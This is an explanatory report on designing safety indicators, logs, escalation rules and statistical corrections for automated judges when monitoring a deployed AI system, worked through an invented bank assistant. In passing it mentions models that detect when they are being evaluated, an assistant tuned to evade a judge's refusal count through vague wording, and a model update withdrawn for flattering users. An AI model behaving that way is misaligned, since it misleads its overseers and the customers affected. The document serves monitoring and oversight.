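# Building safety metrics, monitoring and governance records into AI systems from launch

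## What building monitoring in from launch means

Building monitoring in from launch means that, before the first customer uses an AI system, the organisation deploying it sets up a way to find out whether it is doing harm. The organisation chooses what to count, builds the software to count it, settles who must act when a count looks bad, and records who approved what. An organisation that waits for an incident has to do the same work later, when some of the information it needs no longer exists.

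*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitoring" broadly, to mean any kind of measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. The report, NIST AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is an attempt to map the whole subject.

### A bank's assistant

In an invented example, a retail bank launches a language-model assistant that handles 200,000 conversations a month. The assistant answers questions about payments and can act on a customer's account by blocking a card or opening a dispute (a formal claim to get a payment back). If the bank bought the assistant from a software company, that company is the provider (the organisation that puts a system on the market or into service) and the bank is the deployer (the organisation that uses it). A bank that builds its own assistant is both.

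The bank's first job is to name its hazards, a word with a settled meaning in aviation. Under the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2025), the safety management rules of the US Federal Aviation Administration, a hazard is a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an incident or accident. Risk combines the severity of the hazard's effect with its likelihood. The bank has three hazards to worry about:

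- The assistant may tell a fraud victim that they cannot reclaim a payment when in fact they can. This error is quiet. The customer believes the answer and gives up, so the bank's complaint figures can look fine while it happens.
- It may act without the customer's consent. Someone asks what would happen if they blocked their card, and the assistant blocks it.
- It may block the wrong card. A customer with two cards reports one stolen and the assistant blocks the other. The customer now has no usable card, and the thief has one that still works.

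At this volume rare errors add up: one serious mistake in every 10,000 conversations makes 20 a month.

### Testing, measurement, logs and records

Testing before release puts the system through prepared cases and compares what it does with what it should do. Suppose the bank's testers run 1,000 conversations and find no serious error. By a standard rule of thumb, if there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For the bank, that is about 3 in 1,000, or 600 conversations a month. This estimate also assumes that real customers talk like testers. Rao and colleagues point out that most tests before release take place in controlled settings, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them.

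Measurement then continues in live use with safety indicators. A safety indicator is a defined quantity, with a numerator, a denominator and a data source, that shows how often a system does harm or comes close to it. For the wrong-card hazard, the bank could divide the number of blocks that customers report as mistaken by the total number the assistant made that month. This is a lagging indicator because it counts harm that has already occurred. A leading indicator changes before harm occurs. For example, the bank could count how often a software check stops the assistant from blocking a card without the customer's confirmation. No customer is harmed in those cases, but a rising count means that only the check is preventing a growing number of mistakes. The parts of the system that produce these measurements and logs while it runs are called its instrumentation.

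An indicator is hard to interpret without a baseline, its value under known and accepted conditions. The bank also needs a threshold, the value at which it must take a stated action. And it has to watch for drift, a change over time in the system's inputs or in how its outputs relate to the truth. For example, the inputs change when fraudsters invent a new trick, while a new refund rule can make the same answer from the assistant wrong when it used to be right.

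The bank's staff cannot read all 200,000 conversations a month. At five minutes each, reading them would take nearly 17,000 hours, the full-time work of about 100 people. The bank will probably use an automated judge (a classifier or language model that labels outputs in place of a human reviewer) and will then have to find out how often the judge is wrong.

A log is a record of events that the system writes automatically. When a customer objects to a blocked card, the bank needs details that the monthly rate doesn't include: the time, the card, the customer's words, the model version, and whether the assistant asked for confirmation. An audit trail consists of logs and linked records complete enough for someone else to reconstruct what happened and who decided what. Draft standards for AI logging exist, but a bank launching a system now has to settle most of the details itself.

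A governance record documents a human decision about a system, such as an approval, a risk acceptance, an exception or an incident review. It includes reasons that logs don't record, such as why a manager let the assistant block cards after a single request. An escalation rule states who receives which signal from the metrics, by when, what authority they have to act, and what happens if nobody responds. The law may also require providers of regulated products to carry out post-market monitoring, which is the planned collection and review of data on the product in use.

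An organization can easily have plenty of one of these things and none of another. For example, a bank with years of logs but no indicator may well learn about a pattern of wrong refusals from press coverage.

### Where the practice comes from

Other industries worked out much of this before AI, often after people had died. Between 1952 and 1954, seven De Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, crashed and killed 110 people. Several broke up at high altitude and left no survivors or witnesses. David Warren, a fuel chemist at a government laboratory in Melbourne, attended a meeting about the crashes and concluded that the experts had too little data. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Black box invented*, Warren proposed recording cockpit voices and flight data, met limited interest, and built a prototype in a garage at weekends. A later, professionally built version held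 four hours of sound and took eight instrument readings four times a second. In 1967, thirteen years after Warren's proposal, Australia became the first country to require both data and voice recorders in major aircraft.

A flight recorder helps investigators after a crash, while safety management is meant to find hazards before one happens. The FAA applied a safety management rule to airlines in 2015 and extended it in 2024 to commuter and charter operators, air-tour companies and certain aircraft manufacturers. The 2024 final rule, *Safety Management Systems*, contrasts the older habit of analysing past accidents with a duty to look for hazards first. Operators must look for hazards whenever they introduce a new system, and must judge whether a safeguard will make the risk acceptable before they put it in place. The FAA estimated the 2024 rule's costs in dollars but described its benefits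 only in words.

*An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) describes how the reporting of suspected side effects became systematic after thalidomide, a drug that caused malformations in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Britain introduced the Yellow Card, a standard form for such reports, in 1964, and ten countries joined a World Health Organization programme in 1968. By 2014 the British scheme had received over 750,000 reports, according to the UK regulator MHRA's press release, *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*. But voluntary reporting misses most reactions, and *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* gives an estimate that only 10% of serious ones in the UK are reported. The bank should expect its complaints line to miss most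 problems too.

Banks developed their own monitoring practices around statistical models for credit and pricing. Under guidance from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, OCC (2011), monitoring begins when a bank first puts a model into production for business use. Validation, the check that a model performs as expected, starts earlier and continues afterwards. The regulator also expected banks to log every change to a model's code in a form that auditors could check. US regulators replaced this text in April 2026 (see the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps ongoing monitoring but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a US bank used an assistant like the one in the invented example, the guidance that looks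 most relevant would therefore not cover it. The regulators add only that a bank's existing risk practices should guide its controls for such tools.

Software engineers came to the same idea while trying to make services reliable. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, has engineers work out before a launch what will happen when a machine or rack fails. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes the dedicated team the company set up to audit new products against its reliability standards. Under the production readiness review in Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, a service has to meet accepted standards before the reliability engineers take responsibility for it. This is probably the tradition that an AI team knows best, but it carries over only in part, because a fluent wrong answer about a refund is harder to notice than an outage. Rao and colleagues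 judge that software teams' existing monitoring tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

### Why launch matters

Nobody can recover an event that the system did not log. Suppose that four months after launch the bank learns that its assistant has been turning fraud victims away. If it kept the assistant's answers but not what the customers said had happened, it cannot tell the wrong refusals from the right ones. It cannot work out how many people lost money, and it has no list of customers to write to. Investigators of the early Comet crashes also lacked the records they needed, and later improvements in recorders could not supply them for those flights.

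A baseline is also easiest to get early, and without one it is hard to tell whether anything has changed. Fornasier and colleagues recount that in 1961 an Australian doctor, McBride, wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations occurred in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5%. McBride could tell that 20% was alarming because he knew the usual rate. For the bank, the natural baseline is how often its own staff wrongly refuse a fraud claim. It can measure this while staff still handle these conversations, but much less easily once the assistant has taken over. If it starts counting in month six, its baseline will be the assistant's performance at that point, including its errors.

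Responsibility for safety is easier to assign before launch than after an incident. Under the FAA's rules, an airline must name an accountable executive who controls the money and the staff, and must identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. Before launch, these decisions are a fairly routine matter of writing job descriptions, but after an incident they involve blame, and the people best placed to say who was responsible have reasons to be careful. Thresholds are also easier to agree on before anyone has a successful product to defend.

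But some monitoring needs become visible only in use. Doctors know little about a drug's rare or slow side effects when regulators license it, however good the trials were. Similarly, the bank may find that customers bring the assistant problems nobody planned for, such as a partner who controls their account, and it will have no indicator for them. Early choices about what to measure can also do damage. Participants in NIST's workshops raised Goodhart's law, which holds that measures tend to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve them, and the streetlight effect, in which people often look where data happen to be available.

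So the design has to allow for revision, and older practice offers some ways to do that. The FAA requires an airline to repeat the whole risk management process when its safety assessment turns up a new hazard. When a bank could not validate a model before use because data were scarce, the OCC expected it to document the gap, tell the people relying on the model, and add other controls. The invented bank could set a date for reviewing its indicators and keep raw events long enough to apply new indicators to past data. Storing those events raises privacy concerns, which Rao and colleagues list among the barriers to monitoring, and fraud victims' conversations are sensitive. Still, the bank cannot later recover events it never logged, so it seems sensible to take more care before launch over what the system logs than over perfecting the first set of indicators.

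### What NIST found in 2026

NIST AI 800-4 gives a fair idea of how much guidance the bank could look up. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and a larger one with 157 attendees. (These figures add up to 216, but the report elsewhere gives a total of over 250.) The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and following citations. Two reviewers sorted participants' comments into six categories of monitoring, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers the same way. The examples in the right-hand column below apply these categories to the bank.

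| Category | NIST's question, in short | In the bank case |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are answers about reclaiming payments still correct after a rule change? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Does card blocking work at three in the morning? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do customers understand that they are asking for a block? |
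| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Can a fraudster get someone else's card blocked? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Do disputes meet the legal time limits? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do wrong refusals fall mostly on one group of customers? |

The researchers acknowledge that the categories overlap. Acting without consent could count as a failure of functionality or of human factors, and the bank loses nothing by measuring it under either.

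Their main finding is that practitioners agree monitoring is needed, but best practices, validated methods and common terms remain "nascent". Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how. They asked how to establish baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Other problems included too few reliable sets of correct answers to check outputs against, and logs scattered across distributed infrastructure. Some very basic questions also remain open. One participant asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

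The report's evidence is qualitative, and most of it predates the summer of 2025. The smaller workshops were by invitation, and the researchers did not try to count how many organisations lack a baseline or a working log, so the report does not measure how badly companies monitor their systems. It does show that informed people in government and industry could not point to a standard set of methods. The bank therefore has no accepted list of indicators for wrongly refused fraud claims to copy, and will have to work one out from its own hazards.

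## Choosing safety indicators from the ways a system can do harm

A bank that has to work out its own indicators can borrow a procedure from the chemical industry. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the industry's trade association wrote it after an investigation into major incidents at BP's Grangemouth site. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) begins by arguing that too many organisations rely on counts of failures, so they discover that a safeguard has decayed only after something has gone wrong.

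### From a harm to an indicator

HSE's guide also covers staffing and periodic review, but its core is four steps. The steps are easiest to follow when applied to the bank's least noticeable hazard, the wrongly refused fraud claim.

1. List the harms, in terms of what happens to a person. "The assistant gives inaccurate answers" is too vague to count. "A customer with a valid fraud claim gives up because the assistant said no" is something the bank could look for. HSE suggests drawing on past incidents, near misses and audits, and involving the workforce. For the bank, that means the people who handle fraud claims now.
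2. Trace the chain of events that leads to each harm. A customer describes a payment. The assistant asks how it came about, or fails to. It looks up the refund rules, applies them and tells the customer that they have no claim. The customer then asks for a member of staff or gives up, and a customer who gives up loses the money.
3. Find the points on the chain that the bank can observe. It can log which questions the assistant asked and which version of the rules it looked up, and it can read the answer. It cannot see a customer deciding not to bother, although it can see that no dispute followed.
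4. Choose at least one lagging and one leading indicator. HSE sets the lagging one first: managers write down what success would look like, such as "no customer with a valid claim gets a refusal", and count the failures. They then pick the steps that success depends on and measure whether those steps are happening.

For wrong refusals, the lagging indicator could be the share of refusals that a fraud specialist finds wrong on review. A leading indicator could be the share of refusals in which the assistant never asked how the payment came about, since the answer often decides the claim. To choose which steps to track, HSE advises looking for those that people must get right every time, that tend to deteriorate, or that happen most often. It also advises keeping the set small, because busy managers lose interest in a long list.

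Lagging indicators alone are a poor guide when the worst events are rare. The *Safety Management Manual* from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, points out that there may be one accident in a year or none, which is too few to show a trend and may lead an organisation to think it is safer than it is. Leading indicators give managers something to watch in the meantime. The Institution of Chemical Engineers cautions that leading indicators do not predict the future either. They give someone a chance to act, which seems a more modest and defensible claim.

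Industries disagree about which indicators are leading and which are lagging. HSE treats a near miss as lagging, because a safeguard has already failed, while the vehicle standard UL 4600 treats an unexpected activation of a fail-safe as leading. Under the definition used for the bank, near misses are leading. Measuring both the harm and something that happens before it matters more than the label.

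### What a complete definition contains

"Wrong refusals" is only a name, and two teams could calculate it differently without either making a mistake. ICAO wants each definition to cover what the indicator measures, its purpose, its units and calculation, where the data come from, how often staff collect and report them, and who does each job. For the bank, a complete definition has seven parts:

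- The numerator is the exact event. The bank has to decide, for example, whether "these payments are usually final" counts as a refusal.
- The denominator is the number of opportunities for that event. If the assistant refuses 1,000 claims in a month and 50 of those refusals are wrong, the rate is 5% of refusals but only 0.025% of all conversations. The larger figure is the useful one, because it tells the bank how far a customer can trust a "no".
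- The data source is the log, sample or complaint file that supplies the count.
- The delay is the time between an event and its appearance in the figures. An indicator based on complaints might run months behind, while the assistant goes on refusing people.
- The owner is the person who has to act on the figure. Other people may collect and check it.
- The threshold should come from the management team, HSE says, and not from the person responsible for the activity.
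- The required action is what the owner does at the threshold. Without it, as HSE says, there is little point in collecting the information.

The choice of denominator gets harder when a system takes many steps to complete a task. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out tasks, gives two measures of how often a human supervisor has to intervene: the share of tasks that needed intervention, and the number of interventions divided by the number of steps. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a system takes ten steps per task and 20 of 100 tasks need one intervention each, which is 20% of tasks and 2% of steps. If a new version takes 20 steps per task and 30 tasks need one intervention each, the rate per step falls to 1.5% while the share of tasks needing intervention rises to 30%.

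### Indicators that test a safety argument

Makers of automated vehicles define safety indicators more strictly. UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its third edition, published in March 2023, added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the product is safe for a particular use and environment.

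A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones. In an example from slides by the engineer Philip Koopman (2021), the claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians rests on three others: it detects them, it manoeuvres around them, and it stops if it cannot manoeuvre. Each needs its own evidence. A safety performance indicator (SPI) checks whether a specific claim still holds in real use by comparing a measured value with a threshold. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs repair.

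Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, use this definition to exclude some metrics. Smooth cornering is an ordinary performance indicator rather than an SPI, because passengers like it but it may have little to do with crashes. A camera's 1% rate of missed objects is not an SPI either, until someone works out how well the camera must perform given the vehicle's other sensors. They also warn against reading too much into one event. If the safety case allows for one incident of some type in every 100 million kilometres, a single incident could be the one the engineers expected, and only the record of the whole fleet can show whether the rate is too high.

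*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that crossing an SPI's threshold shows that the claim is false, but staying within it does not show that the claim is true. UL 4600 does not accept a set made up only of lagging indicators, and its guidance recommends recalibrating leading indicators by comparing them with later outcomes. Ratiu and colleagues go further and propose "meta-SPIs", which test the indicators themselves. One would go off when a vehicle has an accident that no lower-level indicator gave warning of, and another when new violations arrive before staff have finished analysing the last ones. The researchers call this initial work and have yet to validate it, but the bank could adopt the accident check with little extra work. Whenever it confirmed a serious harm, it would ask which indicator should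 have given warning.

### Key risk and key control indicators

Risk managers use separate indicators for the hazard and the safeguard. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this practice to developers of the most capable AI models. It pairs key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for the level of risk, with key control indicators, which are proxies for how well the safeguards work. If a risk indicator reaches a certain threshold, the paired control indicator must reach a threshold too.

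In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking test requires a stated level of security to keep the yearly chance of large economic damage below 1%. They concede that nobody can yet establish such links with much confidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later used the pairing as one basis for scoring developers' published policies. The calculation is much easier for the bank because it can count both parts of the pair.

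Take the hazard of a card block that the customer never agreed to. Suppose that the assistant tries to block 4,000 cards a month, and that a separate confirmation step is meant to stop any block without a "yes" from the customer. The step is imperfect, because a customer may say "yes" to some other question. Let *r* be the share of attempted blocks that lack consent, *k* the share of those that the confirmation step stops, and *t* the share of attempts that the bank will tolerate going through without consent. The bank then needs

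*r* × (1 − *k*) ≤ *t*, which means *k* ≥ 1 − *t*/*r*.

Here *r* is the key risk indicator and *k* the key control indicator. If the bank tolerates two such blocks a month, *t* is 0.05%. If 40 attempts lack consent, *r* is 1% and the confirmation step has to stop 95% of them. If a model update raises the number to 200, *r* is 5% and the same step has to stop 99%. Campos and colleagues recommend that a developer pause work when it cannot meet the required control level. The bank's equivalent would be to remove the assistant's ability to block cards.

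An engineer following UL 4600 would start from the claim that the assistant blocks a card only with the customer's consent. Two smaller claims support it, that the assistant asks before it tries to block and that the confirmation step catches the cases where it did not ask. Suppose the confirmation step stops 198 of the 200 attempts after the update. The two remaining blocks are within the bank's tolerance, so the main claim still holds. But the claim that the assistant asks first has failed, and the argument for safety now depends almost entirely on the confirmation step. The SPI shows which part of the argument no longer holds, while the risk and control pair shows how strong the safeguard needs to be. The bank should probably track both, since it can get them from the same events.

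It cannot get either from the number of stopped blocks alone. If that number falls from 198 to about 100, the assistant may have become more careful, or the confirmation step may have started missing half the cases. To tell which, someone has to check whether the blocks that went through had consent.

### Numeric targets for a triage assistant

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) describes a file, readable by both software and people, that sets out what an AI agent may do, what it must refer to a human, what it must log and which targets apply. One example covers an assistant that suggests how urgently a patient needs care. The assistant must pass the case to a clinician if the patient has a red-flag symptom, vital signs are missing, its confidence is below 0.8, or the patient is 65 or over and has chest pain.

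The card sets two targets, each over 30 days. The median time for a clinician to receive and review a case should be 15 minutes, and clinicians should judge at least 90% of the referrals to have been warranted. It also counts three events as automatic failures: the assistant issues a diagnosis, issues a prescription, or triages a patient without vital signs. Any of these triggers a plan for backing out of the deployment. Because the threshold for these events is in effect zero, a good monthly average can't hide one very bad case.

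Neither target counts patients with a red flag whom the assistant fails to refer, the error that would worry most doctors. Suppose 100 patients need a clinician and the assistant refers only the ten most obvious. It scores 100% because every referral is warranted, but the other 90 patients are not referred. A clinician could check for missed referrals by reviewing a random sample of the cases that the assistant did not refer. The median has a similar but smaller gap, since it doesn't limit how long the slowest half of cases wait. Mavračić offers the card as an example for a test environment and reports no results from live use, so its numbers illustrate the format but don't show what a hospital should accept.

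A companion card for a bank's payments agent sets a target of 1% for payment attempts that break the policy, which would permit 100 violations in 10,000 attempts. Most of the protection therefore comes from the automatic failures, which include transfers to a party under sanctions, transfers without identity checks, and overrides without two people's approval.

### How indicators mislead

ICAO expects an organisation's first indicators to measure whatever is easy to capture, but an easy measure may have little connection to the harm. IChemE gives the example of the lost-time injury rate, which counts injuries that keep people off work but does not show whether a plant is developing a process-safety problem. The bank's equivalent would be customer satisfaction, because a fraud victim who is wrongly refused may well give a top rating if the reply was quick and polite.

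The remedy is to place each measure on the chain of events and ask how the harm could rise without the measure changing. Later, the bank can compare its leading and lagging figures. HSE treats poor leading figures with good outcomes as a sign that managers are measuring the wrong thing, for instance counting induction courses when they should be measuring competence at one dangerous task. Good leading figures with poor outcomes suggest that the safeguard itself does not work.

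Incident counts can also mislead when they lack a denominator. In ICAO's example, air traffic controllers record three altitude deviations in July and six in August, while traffic doubles. The rate therefore stays the same, although the manual says it fell. US crash reports for automated vehicles have had this gap. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, the road safety regulator NHTSA said it would consider requiring companies to report fleet sizes and miles travelled as well as crashes. The bank can avoid the problem by logging every attempted action from launch, including the ones that go well.

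A count can also fall because people report less. When NHTSA revised its crash-reporting order in 2025, it added a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes of automated vehicles and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Both changes would lower the number of reports even if the vehicles crashed just as often. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) objected that the new order did little about companies that under-report. The bank could similarly lower its count of complaints by moving the complaint button two menus deeper. Staff should therefore mark every change of definition on the chart and recalculate the older figures under the new rule where the data allow. They also need a source that does not depend on complaints, such as calls to a random sample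 of customers whom the assistant refused.

Targets are subject to Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in the 1970s when discussing monetary policy. Pressure to improve a measure makes it less reliable because there are usually easier ways to change the number than fixing the problem. ICAO describes this effect in safety reporting, where staff stop reporting if managers set a maximum number of reports and report trivia if they set a minimum.

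With AI, the pressure can also change the system itself. If the bank's engineers adjust the assistant until an automated judge finds fewer wrong refusals, the assistant may replace "no" with "you may wish to consider your options", which would lower the refusal count while victims still gave up. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that test users had liked but that turned out to flatter people.

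ICAO's remedy for safety reports is to watch the trend without setting a target. Where the bank needs a target, it can add a second indicator that would get worse if someone gamed the first. For a refusal target, this could be the share of fraud conversations that lead to a dispute. It also seems wise to keep one set of human-reviewed conversations away from the engineers who tune the assistant, and not to tie their bonuses to the indicators.

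### Three indicators for the bank

The bank's risk committee sets the thresholds before launch, using two figures invented for this example: 2% of the bank staff's refusals of fraud claims are wrong, and the assistant tries to block 4,000 cards a month. The 97.5% limit for the confirmation step comes from the formula for *k*, with *r* at 2%. Wrong refusals also need a leading indicator, such as the share of refusals in which the assistant never asked how the payment came about.

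| | Wrong refusals (lagging) | Actions without consent (lagging) | Stopped card blocks (leading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Refusals that a fraud specialist judges to be wrong | Card blocks and disputes that went ahead without a clear "yes" from the customer | Card blocks that the confirmation step stopped because the customer had not said "yes" |
| Denominator | All refusals in the sample, including vague ones such as "these payments are usually final" | All card blocks and disputes that the assistant carried out, with a separate rate for each | All card blocks that the assistant tried to make |
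| Data source | Transcripts of a random sample of conversations about fraud | Action log, which an automated judge compares with the transcripts; staff check each case it flags | Log of the confirmation step |
| Delay | Two weeks | One day | One hour |
| Owner | Head of fraud claims | Head of card operations | Lead engineer for the assistant |
| Threshold | Above 2% in a month | Above 0.05% in a month, or about two card blocks | Above 2% or below 0.5% in a week |
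| Required action | Staff take over all refusals, and the bank contacts customers who may have had a wrong answer | Staff put right every case they find; above the threshold, the bank switches off the type of action concerned | Above 2%, engineers look for the cause and test that the step stops at least 97.5% of blocks without consent; below 0.5%, they run scripted cases to check that it still works |

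## Measuring the indicators in live use

The bank can count stopped card blocks from the confirmation step's log, but the software doesn't detect wrong refusals. A fraud specialist has to read the conversation to find one, so the bank has to estimate their rate from a sample of conversations.

### Full counts and samples

A full count has no sampling error, but it can still be wrong. If the log shows 4,000 attempted blocks in a month and 80 of them were stopped, the rate is 2%. However, a slow connection may make the assistant send one request three times, or the logging service may fail for an hour and lose attempts from both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves the rate looking normal. The bank can check the log against the card system's records. If the card system carried out 3,940 blocks and the log accounts for only 3,920, either the log lost 20 or 20 bypassed the confirmation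 step.

The simplest way to measure wrong refusals is to read a random sample, in which every conversation has the same chance of selection. If 0.63% of all conversations contain a wrong refusal, specialists who read 1,000 would find about six, but they could easily find three or ten by chance.

A risk-weighted sample can find more wrong refusals in the same reading time. Suppose a software filter picks out 20,000 conversations in which the assistant appears to have refused a refund. Specialists read one in 20 of these (1,000 conversations) and one in 250 of the other 180,000 (720 conversations). They find 50 wrong refusals in the first group and one in the second, a vague answer that the filter missed. Each case in the first group represents 20 conversations and the case in the second represents 250, so the estimate is 50 × 20 + 1 × 250 = 1,250 a month, or about 0.63% of conversations. That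 is roughly 6% of refusals, well above the bank's 2% threshold. Dividing 51 by 1,720 without applying the weights would give 3% of conversations, nearly five times too high. The single vague refusal accounts for a fifth of the estimate, which is a good reason not to sample the low-risk group too thinly.

Selection within each group has to be random, so specialists cannot simply read the conversations that led to complaints.

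### How far human reviewers agree

Specialists also make mistakes, and simple percentages can hide them when the harm is rare. Imagine that two specialists read the same 1,000 conversations and each marks 20 as wrong refusals, but only five conversations appear on both lists. They agree on 970 of the 1,000, which is 97%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

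κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked 2% of conversations at random would agree about 96.1% of the time, so kappa here is only about 0.23. Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial" agreement. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises using an automated judge only where people would reach that level of agreement with one another.

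The bank should therefore have two specialists independently label some of the same conversations and a third resolve any disagreements. Each ruling can go into a written guide, so that a statement such as "these payments are usually final" gets the same label every time. The corrections below assume that the human label is correct, so any error in it carries over into the results.

### Correcting an automated judge

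From a sample, the bank can estimate how many customers it has misled, but it can't identify most of them. To find them, it could have a language model read all 200,000 conversations and flag apparent wrong refusals. Language models can be quite inaccurate judges. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's preferences with people's in about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers and found that the two matched 68% of the time. People's preferences between chatbot answers are probably harder to predict than how a refund rule applies, but the bank still has to measure how accurate its own judge is.

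It needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of real wrong refusals that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

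Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

Suppose the bank's judge flags 1.5% of conversations, or 3,000 a month, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. The estimated rate of wrong refusals is (0.015 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.79, which is 0.63%, or about 1,270 a month. The judge catches about 1,010 of these and misses about 250. The other 1,990 or so flags are false alarms, from 1% of the almost 199,000 ordinary conversations, so only about a third of the flags are correct.

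The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If it is 0.985, the numerator is zero and every flag is a false alarm. If it is 0.995, the estimate doubles to 1.26%, or about 2,500 wrong refusals. Specialists who label 1,000 random conversations can measure specificity only to within about 0.6 percentage points. Including that uncertainty with Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the bank a 95% interval from zero to about 2,900 wrong refusals a month, which is too wide to support many decisions.

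Specialists can better estimate how many flags are correct by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they read 300 of the 3,000 and find about 100 correct flags, the total number of correct flags is probably between 860 and 1,180. If specificity were 0.985, they would find no correct flags. They also need to read some unflagged conversations to estimate how many cases the judge misses.

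### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, combines many judge labels with a few human ones and does not require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The basic version takes the judge's rate over all conversations and subtracts its average error in a random sample that people have also labelled. Suppose the judge flags 1.5% of all conversations as wrong refusals. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 18, while specialists find eight. The judge overcounted by ten in 1,000, or one percentage point, so the estimate is 1.5% − 1.0% = 0.5%.

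A refined version, called PPI++, decides how much weight (λ) to give the judge:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

The bank's estimate is 0.8% with λ at 0, which ignores the judge, and 0.5% with λ at 1, which is the basic version. The best λ for this judge is about one third, which gives 0.7%. The method lowers the estimate somewhat because the sample happened to contain more flags than usual, and so probably more wrong refusals too.

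The table compares five ways for the bank to spend 1,000 human labels when the true rate is 0.63%. The margins are rough because they come from large-sample formulas and so few of the labelled conversations contain a wrong refusal.

| Use of the 1,000 labels | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Label a random sample and ignore the judge | ±0.49 |
| Correct the judge's rate for sensitivity and specificity | ±0.82 |
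| Prediction-powered inference, basic version | ±0.66 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±0.42 |
| Label 300 flagged and 700 unflagged conversations, and weight each group by its size | ±0.27 |

For this harm, the classic correction does worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues give a formula for when that happens. By that formula, when the true rate is 0.63%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 99.4% on both to help. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though a judge did beat them on an easier benchmark.

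Arawjo expresses the benefit of a judge as an effective sample size:

effective labels = human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all conversations))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using the judge if ρ² is below about 0.2. The bank's judge has a ρ² of about 0.27, so 1,000 human labels with the judge are worth about 1,360 without it, which is a modest gain. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. For rare harms, the judge seems most useful for showing specialists where to look.

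Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference gives tighter estimates than the older sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues reply that prediction-powered inference is biased if the harm is more or less common in the labelled set than in live traffic, while the older correction stays accurate as long as the judge's error rates don't change. Both results can be right. A bank that labels a fresh random sample each month can use prediction-powered inference. If it reuses last year's labels, the older correction is safer, provided the judge's error rates are still the same.

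*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly that assumption can fail. The correction divides by *J*, the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so when *J* is small, small errors in the numerator become large errors in the estimate. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates produced a confident result that favoured the wrong model. The bank could make the same mistake when comparing a new version of its assistant with the old one if it corrected both versions' scores with error rates measured on the old one.

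A high *J* is not enough for the bank either. Its judge has a *J* of 0.79, but a change of half a percentage point in its specificity can still reduce the estimate to zero. Fiedler's diagnostic misses this problem because it checks for a small denominator, and for rare harms the trouble is usually in the numerator.

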